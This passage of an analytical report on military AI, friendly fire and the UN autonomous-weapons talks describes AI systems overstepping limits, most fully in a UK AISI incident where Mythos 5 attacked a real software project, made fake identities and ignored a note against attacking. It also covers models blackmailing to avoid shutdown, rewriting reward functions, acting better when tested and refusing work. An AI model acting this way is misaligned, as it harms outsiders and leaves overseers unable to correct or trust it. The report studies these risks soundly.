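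Both groups also failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of the machine. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust, because the number of trials suggests that it includes trials in which people's first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

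*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides stronger evidence of distrust. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close copy of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to resist the system's recommendations, particularly when a strike might cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this resistance.

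*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic versions of their own work, and many of the findings of bias came from online workers with little reason to check anything. People seem to defer to automated systems when they are unsure and can't check, and to resist when they have their own evidence or a lot to lose.

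An officer who distrusts software and overrules its correct identification of a friendly aircraft can cause friendly fire. Kahn and colleagues recall a similar error that killed civilians in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes rejected correct output from the Aegis system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

All of these experiments asked people to respond to advice. Supervising an autonomous weapon is harder, because the weapon attacks without waiting for approval and the supervisor has to notice an error unprompted. The West Point experiment could not measure failures to notice such errors. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

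Making a weapon more accurate can make its supervisor worse at catching the mistakes that remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon picks the wrong target once in 100 attacks and an alert supervisor stops 90% of these mistakes. One attack in 1,000 then goes wrong. Engineers reduce the weapon's mistakes to one in 500 attacks, but the supervisor now sees so few that he stops only half of them. One attack in 1,000 still goes wrong. The army may think it is much safer, especially if it assumes the supervisor still stops 90% of the mistakes.

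Practice with false alarms and deliberately planted errors should help supervisors stay alert, but it doesn't give them more time to check each weapon. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, according to Hindustan Times. Checking each drone for ten seconds would take more than half an hour. A soldier in that position can order the swarm to stop, but can't usefully supervise each attack.

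### Simple weapons and unpredictable ones

Physical limits are the best safeguards for simple weapons. A small attack drone with one warhead, a 20-minute battery and a separately wired fuse timer can make at most one attack, within a known distance and time, even if it misidentifies a truck, malfunctions or is fooled by a decoy. Keeping friendly troops outside that distance protects them without anyone having to understand the software. A fibre-optic cable or a working stop link adds protection as long as somebody is watching. There are no accident figures to confirm that these measures work, but the engineering reasoning behind them is very reliable.

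Physical limits offer less protection as weapons fly further, stay airborne longer and carry more ammunition. A commander can keep troops out of a five-kilometre circle for 20 minutes, but not out of a province for two days. The army then depends on target recognition, correct navigation, testing and supervision. These work only to the extent that people have predicted how the system will behave and what it will encounter.

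An AI system's behavior is hardest to predict when it interprets orders and makes its own plans. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) imagines eight surveillance drones, controlled by such a system, watching a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. The commander tells them to ignore it, and one drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The link works and the order is genuine, so encryption and anti-jamming equipment would not help. The scenario shows one way control could fail, but not how likely that is.

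Sahoo proposes testing before deployment whether corrections really change a system's behaviour, and sending small, harmless corrections during missions to see whether it still obeys. A system that missed a scheduled check-in could take only reversible actions until contact returned. This is a reasonable compromise on the communications dilemma for a scout, which can keep watching, but it would effectively ban a weapon from firing under jamming, a restriction armies in Ukraine have already shown they won't accept.

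The most useful part of the proposal is enforcing the restrictions from outside the AI system, by cutting off its access to tools. For a weapon, that could be a separate switch between the planning software and the trigger. The system's plans would then matter less, just as a small drone's flight software matters less once a timer has disabled the fuse. But someone still has to decide when the switch should open, and Sahoo's scoring shows how easily that can go wrong. To pass the test for large corrections, a system must make at least 90% of the change its operator intended. If a commander recalls ten armed drones and nine come back, the system could score 90% and pass even if the tenth attacks.

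## Whether AI models would act against their commanders

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference that a simulated drone had killed its operator. He said the drone's job was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision. Verdict quotes him as saying that "it got its points by killing that threat", so an operator who said no kept it from earning points. After further training taught the drone not to kill the operator, according to PolitiFact, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used.

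None of this had happened. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the conference, published a correction on 2 June. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes Hamilton's admission that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The War Zone reports that he told the society the Air Force had never tested armed AI in this way, "real or simulated". He also said that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

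A thought experiment can show how a badly chosen goal might produce such behaviour, but not how likely the behaviour is. The detail about the tower is the most useful part.

### How a score can reward disobedience

Suppose a simulated drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and nothing else affects its score. There are ten sites, and the drone has missiles to spare, but the operator will veto four strikes because friendly troops are too close. If the drone obeys, it scores 60. If it kills the operator before any order arrives and then destroys all ten sites, it scores 100.

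The obvious remedy is to deduct points, say 50, for killing the operator. Another is to award points only for sites the operator has approved.

| What the drone does | Original score | With 50 points off for killing the operator | With points only for approved sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys every veto | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, then attacks all ten sites | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the radio tower, then attacks all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 0 |
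| Overstates its evidence, so the operator approves two more sites | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Deducting points for killing the operator makes that a bad choice, but the drone can still earn the 40 points by getting around the veto another way. If the programmers also penalise attacks on the tower, the drone can fly behind a hill where the signal doesn't reach. Penalties stop the drone from evading the veto only if the programmers think of every route in advance.

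Awarding points only for approved sites works much better, because the drone now gains by keeping the operator alive and the link open. But armies at war would resist this rule because jamming can cut the link. The rule also leaves the less obvious problem in the last row, where a drone exaggerates its evidence and gets approval for two strikes that the operator would have vetoed. The friendly troops near those two sites are then in as much danger as if the drone had killed the operator.

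Hamilton's story leaves out how a drone would learn any of this. In ordinary trial-and-error training, it could learn to shoot the operator only if the simulation included an operator it could hit and it scored better when it tried. Recognition software in cheap attack drones mostly learns from labelled pictures, not from scores for whole missions. A general AI model, by contrast, has been trained on enough text about radios and command posts to work out the effect of destroying one without trying it first.

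The nearest laboratory result comes from language models. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. According to a 2026 review of such experiments by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training against cheating did not eliminate the behaviour.

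### What armies use general models for

Armies already use general AI models, mainly to handle information. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to support battle management and targeting. Agents are programs that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", although its revised targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, supplies AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran.

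An agent of this kind might combine drone video, intercepted messages and a list of friendly positions, then propose a target. A person would have to approve the target before the agent's mistake could kill anyone. The most likely accident is that the agent, without disobeying anyone, relies on an hour-old list, and an officer approves a strike on a building that a friendly platoon has since entered.

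If the model were inside the weapon, no person would be involved between its decision and the strike. For now, the ability to work out that a commander is in the way and the ability to fire are mostly found in separate systems. An army could remove the protection this separation gives without changing its drones, by letting an AI agent launch and direct them.

War games give some idea of the advice models would offer. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight invented countries through simulated crises. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. This is a good reason not to let a model choose a strategy, but it doesn't show that models would disobey a commander, because they were playing governments and had no commander.

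### Tests of shutdown and sabotage

Experiments on shutdown are more directly relevant. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 major models in invented scenarios where someone was about to shut them down or replace them. In the best-known scenario, a model managing a company's email could prevent its shutdown by blackmailing an executive, and models from several developers did so.

Uuk and colleagues consider this weak evidence of self-preservation. In the scenarios, the model could preserve its goal only through a harmful act, so it may have been solving the problem it was given. Some models also reasoned about what was good for the company rather than their own survival. In other experiments, some models have concealed their actions or behaved differently when they seemed to be unobserved.

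Whether a model "really" wants to survive or is playing a part that the scenario suggested matters for predicting its behaviour, even if a soldier has little reason to care. If the wording of the task prompts the behaviour, an army can avoid some of it by choosing its words carefully. But military orders are full of such wording. An order like "The enemy will try to stop you; complete the mission at all costs" might prompt a model to treat a recall as interference.

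The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tested whether models would sabotage their own employer. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four models work as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, but two of the models often refused to do the work. Refusal would be more dangerous in a weapon, because an air-defence system that refused to fire at a real missile could get its own side killed.

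In a later round, UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. These results are mostly reassuring because the models rarely acted against the people using them, but a 7% rate would be far too high for a system connected to a missile launcher.

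### The attack on a real software project

The most informative case was an accident during a hacking exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

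In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The agents were supposed to be working independently, so this is a concern for anyone planning a swarm.

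The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes overstepped the limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

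Mythos 5 pursued the task that AISI had set, and an outsider stood in the way. It did not turn on AISI the way Hamilton's imaginary drone turned on its operator, so the case is closer to Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice than to mutiny. But an armed system that pursued its objective like this could still harm a friendly platoon standing between it and that objective.

AISI terminated every run within an hour of the alert. This is a good example of Chin and colleagues' point that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. With an armed system, a similar delay could leave a commander unable to stop a missile before it landed.

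### Why an order did not always stop it

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the malicious code went in, to find out why Mythos 5 attacked. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 edits.

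The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 attacked anyway in 3 of 25 runs. This instruction was the closest thing in these experiments to a recall order. A 12% failure rate would be far too high for a weapon, and with only 25 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A commander's order might work better, because this instruction was in the model's own notes, among statements that contradicted it, and did not come from the user.

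Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was part of the exercise. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think a drive to complete the task probably caused it, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training methods to confirm this.

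An armed system that had spent most of its training in simulations could make a similar mistake about friendly troops. People can also cause the confusion. Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company searched its transcripts, including a closer look at 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as serious. That suggests such incidents are rare, but armies often train with the same equipment they fight with, so someone could easily leave an exercise setting on by mistake.

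In two sets of tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders more often than the other models did. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack on the project 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

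The low figures may understate how often the models would attack. When GPT-5.5 held back, its stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be an overstatement, because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated, and it might be more careful with real targets.

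### Six ways to lose control of an agent

Sahoo's *The Controllability Trap*, published in March 2026, lists six ways commanders could lose control of military AI agents. The AISI incident makes some of these warnings more concrete. The paper reports no experiments, so the right-hand column of the table below gives the closest recorded case for each failure.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Nearest real case |
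| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the commander | Mythos 5 treated an outsider as part of its exercise |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs despite a note telling it not to |
| Belief resistance | The agent acts on its own view of the facts over the commander's | Mythos 5 kept attacking after 16 edits to its notes |
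| Commitment irreversibility | Small authorised steps add up to something nobody can undo | None in these tests |
| State divergence | The commander's idea of what the agent is doing goes out of date | AISI noticed the unsanctioned actions three days after they began |
| Cascade severance | One agent's odd behaviour makes the others defensive, until the group resists correction | None in these tests |

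A hypothetical example shows how commitment irreversibility could arise. An agent could move ten drones forward in short stages, each within its authority, until none had enough battery left to return. Even if the agent then obeyed a genuine recall order, the drones could not come back.

Sahoo considers four of the six failures to have no counterpart in older military machines, which is a little too strong. One of the four is cascade severance, but the Patriot batteries that reinforced one another's false reports in 2003 came close to it. Sahoo accepts that state divergence has a partial precedent, and a good example is the officer who readied the launchers without realising they were in automatic mode. Unlike those older systems, an AI model can produce a reason for carrying on.

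### How strong the evidence is

In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to settle the dispute over loss of control. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that theorists consider necessary for an AI system to escape human control. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

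The review rated six properties "weakly plausible": acting autonomously, pursuing an unintended goal learned in training, persuading people, gaming rewards, resisting shutdown, and strategic deception. It rated models' ability to copy themselves "speculative", because the two studies disagreed, and their awareness of their own situation "weakly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean that the danger is improbable.

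Sceptics can find support in the review. The reviewers chose influential studies, which tend to be the ones with striking results, and still found no strong evidence for any of the eight properties. Under stricter marking, five of the six "weakly plausible" properties would drop to "speculative", and only deception would keep its rating. Three of the review's six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, so they had no obvious motive to play down the danger. The review also cites a warning by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues that research on scheming AI may be repeating an error of the 1970s, when researchers read too much into apes' use of signs.

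But the review covers models only up to mid-2025, and parts of it are out of date. Models in 2026 often recognise that they are being tested, so its rating for situational awareness now looks too low. Uuk and colleagues also argue that a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities would be irresponsible, so the evidence may remain weak even if the danger is real. Weak evidence should therefore not be taken as reassurance, but it isn't a reason to believe in the danger either, because by that reasoning a lack of evidence would support any fear.

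AISI accidentally ran something close to a realistic test, with a live internet connection, real people and no scenario designed to provoke deception. The incident is strong evidence that a capable model will sometimes exceed its limits to finish a hard task. It provides very little evidence about whether models resist shutdown for their own sake, because nobody was threatening to shut Mythos 5 down.

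### From a hacking test to a weapon

None of these experiments put a model in charge of a weapon, and Järviniemi and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over from hacking exercises to other tasks. Hacking rewards finding a way round the rules, so it may bring out behaviour that would be rarer in a system that directs drones. The results also have almost no bearing on small drones that can only recognise trucks.

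The results are more worrying for an agent that plans missions. Mythos 5 overstepped its limits when the task was long and difficult and the intended route seemed blocked, and an enemy army will try to create those conditions. Armies may also want some of a model's usual safeguards removed, since a model that refuses to help with attacks is of little use to them.

The AISI figures cannot be converted into an accident rate for weapons. In the same set of scenarios, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and part of that drop may be because the newer model was better at recognizing tests. An army that approves one version of an agent therefore knows little about how the next will behave, even if their names are nearly the same.

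Asking a model what it would do is a particularly poor way to decide whether to approve it. In the replays, six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that the attack would harm real people. The gap between their answers and their actions was smaller when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, but a model that correctly answers every question about protecting friendly troops could still attack them on a mission.

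A better test would be the one that Hamilton said the Air Force had never run. Engineers could put the agent in charge of simulated drones, let it destroy five of six radars, and then recall it because friendly troops had captured the sixth. They would repeat this hundreds of times with different terrain, orders and radio conditions, and count the drones that came back. They could hide these runs among ordinary training missions to make the test harder to recognise. If even one drone in a thousand carried on, the army would know that it needed a switch to cut the agent off from the weapons. Fitting the switch would be wise even if every drone returned, because the agent might have recognised the test.

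## What the United Nations talks have produced

Thirteen years of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have not produced a binding rule on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on what an instrument might contain. In November the Convention's parties told the group to write one by 2028, without deciding whether it should be legally binding. Some of the agreed measures would also protect the troops who launch a weapon, especially limits on where and how long it operates and a way to switch it off. But the diplomats wrote the measures mainly to protect civilians, so they leave gaps in the protection of soldiers.

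### From informal meetings to a draft

The parties took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chairperson to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Informal meetings continued until 2016, when the parties decided to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, in which states discuss and draft possible rules. In 2019 the Group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped draft and has cited ever since, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. They affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people cannot delegate responsibility for obeying it to machines. Under another principle, states that develop such weapons should consider protection against hacking and false data. This is directly relevant to the danger of an enemy takeover,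 but a state can easily claim to have considered such protection.

In 2023 the parties gave the Group its first three-year mandate, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let states work on the contents of an agreement while they still disagreed about whether it should be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote and repeatedly revised a "rolling text". He called it his "best guess" at what the states could produce in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a document from the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. The Group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, but SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted in its 2026 yearbook that states still disagreed about which weapons to ban and which to restrict.

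The UN General Assembly put pressure on the talks from outside. It decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. In its First Committee, which handles disarmament, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for one that called on the Convention's parties to start negotiating, with five against and nine abstentions. The five were the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents. China abstained. The vote is good evidence that most governments want negotiations, but several of the states best able to build these weapons did not vote for the resolution.

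### Why humanitarian law says little about friendly fire

Humanitarian law requires an army carrying out an attack to distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). These rules do not separate friends from enemies. A commander's own infantry are combatants, so the rules are not meant to protect them from a drone that kills them by mistake.

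Additional Protocol I defines attacks as violence against "the adversary". Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects, but the protocol has no equivalent for friendly troops. Article 51 prohibits attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Suppose a strike on an enemy bunker is likely to kill three villagers and six of the attacker's own soldiers. The commander must weigh the villagers' deaths against the military value of destroying the bunker. The soldiers' deaths do not count as civilian harm, although they would presumably make the strike less worthwhile.

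Humanitarian law developed to limit what warring sides do to each other and to bystanders. Armed forces have mostly dealt with accidents among their own troops through inquiries and discipline, as the US Navy did when it removed the captain of the Gettysburg. The law does give soldiers some protection, including a ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but that ban concerns how cruelly a weapon injures people, not whether it injures the wrong ones. An older clause, which the Group's December 2025 draft repeats, keeps "the civilian population and the combatants" under the principles of humanity where no treaty rule applies. This clause explicitly covers soldiers but is too general to set practical limits on a drone.

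Most of the measures in the Geneva drafts are meant to make armies comply with this law, so they protect a weapon's own side mainly as a by-product. Protecting civilians can sometimes put an army's own soldiers in more danger, because an army that may use a weapon only where there are no civilians will use it mostly near the front, where its own troops are.

### The December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS text of 18 December 2025 is the fullest public version from the last year of talks. A few of its provisions prohibit certain uses outright, but most of the practical safeguards are worded as things that states "should" do.

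The prohibition most relevant to soldiers covers weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). It would protect everyone nearby by ruling out a drone whose users had no idea what it might attack. But the law requires commanders to anticipate harm to civilians. A commander who sent a drone to attack any truck in an area without civilians could argue that they had complied, even if some of the trucks were friendly.

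Another clause would have states ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. States could do this by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of the weapon's operation, and the number of attacks it makes by itself. The draft gives no figures, so a state could decide that 20 minutes over one field was an adequate limit, or two days over a province. A separate clause would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, with the stated aim of reducing harm to civilians.

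The clause against a weapon "significantly" modifying its own mission settings, including by learning during use, comes closest to addressing the danger of a weapon that pursues its goal against its commander's wishes. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that some observers at a January consultation worried about the wording on machine learning, including the word "significantly". They had good reason. Suppose a drone that should disarm after 25 minutes extends that limit by six minutes to reach one last target. Its makers might call the change minor, but a patrol that had planned to enter the area after half an hour would meet an armed drone.

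The draft would have states ensure that someone can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it contains a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism. Because of the "and/or", a drone with a timer but no radio link would comply, even though nobody could stop it before the timer ran out.

Under the draft, states should also test weapons, including in realistic simulations of their use, and train their operators. According to Acheson, some participants objected that the draft only recommended testing, training and legal reviews rather than requiring them. The testing clause does not mention friendly forces, though a realistic battlefield simulation would have to include them.

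The draft does not mention friendly fire by name, but it has a clause on reducing "unintended engagements", a term also used in US Directive 3000.09. It recommends understandable controls, clear instructions and training in what the weapon can and cannot do, much of which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked. The clause on investigating incidents covers only those that may have violated international law, so it would not require an inquiry if a drone accidentally killed soldiers on its own side. The draft also has no clause on hacking, although the 2019 principles mentioned it.

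### What the September report kept

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further rolling text from June 2026, a draft report from July and a revised draft from 3 September, the day before the talks were due to end. The Group officially adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September, but the work ended in the early hours of 5 September because the chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

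The table compares the December draft with the adopted report, as the chair, Human Rights Watch and 日本時事新聞 describe it. For mission settings, it uses a statement Türkiye made a few hours before the adoption.

| Safeguard | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effects that users can anticipate | Ban on use if they cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law, but no separate ban on unpredictable weapons |
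| Limits on time, area and targets | Recommended, without figures | Kept, still without figures |
| No major change of mission settings without a human | Recommended | Still in the text hours before adoption |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, or both | Ability to stop or neutralise the weapon, where feasible |
| Testing and understanding | Realistic simulations, training and instructions | A requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
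| No making or stockpiling of weapons that cannot comply with the law | Included, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Removed |

The main practical safeguards therefore survived in some form, and the limits on time and area are probably the most useful to soldiers. The phrase "where feasible" weakens the deactivation clause, because an army can say that jamming makes a recall link infeasible.

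Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed references to weapons' design and development and to ethical considerations. It blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. Removing the references to design and development could matter a good deal to a weapon's users, because an army can train a crew shortly before a battle but cannot easily add a separate fuse timer or a second way of identifying friendly vehicles by then.

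The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" also changed. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Britain conceded to the United States in 2025 that humanitarian law does not expressly require human control, but argued that armies cannot comply with the law without it. In March 2026 the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and many delegations objected (Varella, 2026, in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The compromise in September was "control and human judgment".

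In the new word order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Human Rights Watch had urged the Group to attach it to both words. Greece also preferred the old wording but, according to a United Nations transcript, told the meeting that it could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. That clarification matters because Russia has said that a higher-level control system could intervene in place of an operator. If such a system had the same fault as the weapon, it might approve the same mistaken attack.

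### Which weapons the text covers

In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explained that the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system depends on what the system can do, not what its makers designed it to do. The description therefore presumably covers air-defence systems such as Patriot when they can fire automatically. Including them is good for the forces that use them, since these systems have caused several of the best-documented accidents.

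The description excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the timing and the specific target, which can be a group, such as an enemy formation they have identified. Drones ordered to attack any tank in a valley are covered, because the drones select which tanks to hit, but drones sent at a set time against one enemy tank company that an officer has identified apparently are not.

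The risk to friendly troops can be nearly the same in both cases. The enemy company may drive off while the drones are on their way, and friendly tanks may take its place. The exclusion probably also covers much of the last-mile guidance that Ukraine uses, since a pilot picks the target before the software takes over. If so, the safeguards on recall and testing would not apply to one of the most common forms of AI guidance in the war.

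Türkiye narrowed the text further by stating for the record that the references to human control do not require constant direct control, and that the clause on mission settings allows autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". This reading is reasonable for navigation but riskier for self-protection, since a Patriot battery was defending itself when it mistook the British Tornado for a missile.

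### How four words disappeared

The clearest example of how the text weakened involves the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it keeps doing what it should. It is explainable if people can find out why it acted as it did. Britain told the Group that traceability usually means being able to reconstruct how an AI system reached an output, including the data behind it.

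None of the four words appears in the December draft. Acheson reports that some participants asked in January for the return of previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The words were back by 1 September. In a Human Rights Watch statement to the Group that day, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked states to preserve provisions requiring all four qualities.

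The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes the objections raised in the next day's debate. The United Arab Emirates and others questioned how predictable and reliable a weapon would have to be. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Britain noted that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, although engineers and governments used the terms widely. Peru, Spain and Panama wanted to keep the requirements.

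Ukraine's delegate made the argument that matters most to a weapon's own side, saying that any responsible user "must necessarily be interested in reliability and predictability", and called the clause common sense. Few delegations had as much recent experience using drones in war, and Ukraine evidently did not think the clause would stop it from fighting.

On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a revised report. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these terms as agreed parts of humanitarian law, but he kept the paragraph because it was very important to many others. He added an explanation of what the terms meant and required. The Group adopted the report less than two days later without any of the four terms.

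How much soldiers lost depends on whether the rest of the text has the same effect. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security had argued on 2 September that much of it did. In their view, users who can anticipate a weapon's effects can essentially predict it, the clauses on testing and biased data help make it reliable, and a requirement that people can understand it covers part of explainability. They therefore thought the text could keep the substance even if the Group could not agree on the words.

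This is fairly convincing for predictability, but less so for reliability. A commander may understand that a drone attacks the wrong side once in 50 flights, but the drone is still unreliable. The two institutions considered traceability the concept least represented elsewhere. They proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, good enough to review how a weapon had functioned. Investigators of friendly fire badly need such records, but had no electronic ones after a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant White.

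### How consensus weakened the text

The Convention's parties decide by consensus, so a state can get a clause dropped without convincing anyone that the clause is wrong. It can keep objecting until the others decide that an agreement without the clause is better than none.

The chair removed a paragraph on making and stockpiling weapons that cannot comply with the law because he could not find a verb that suited everyone. He told the Group on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like treaty language. But "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He suggested that the paragraph might return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the report.

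Supporters of stronger rules were in a weak position because they wanted an agreed text to take to the November conference, while states content with existing law had less to lose if the talks failed. Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum basis for moving forward, and South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September preparatory meeting.

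Consensus also gives states power over procedure. The parties' 2025 annual meeting was scheduled for three days. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, its president took the post on the understanding that the meeting would last only one day, and it ended after 31 minutes. The parties skipped the general debate and adopted little more than the administrative decisions needed to continue their work, including the dates of the Group's next sessions.

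Something similar happened at the Review Conference in Geneva, which ran from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. The parties could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how the Convention was working. They also failed to agree on the introductory part of a final declaration. The official record does not name the states that objected. Advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for obstruction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

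The advantage of consensus is that the United States, Russia and China all accepted the September report. A majority could have written stronger safeguards, but these might have had no effect on the armies of those three countries.

### What the November mandate requires

Before the conference, states disagreed about what the Group should write and how quickly. 日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the decision.

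| Proposal or decision | What the Group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new binding protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new binding protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
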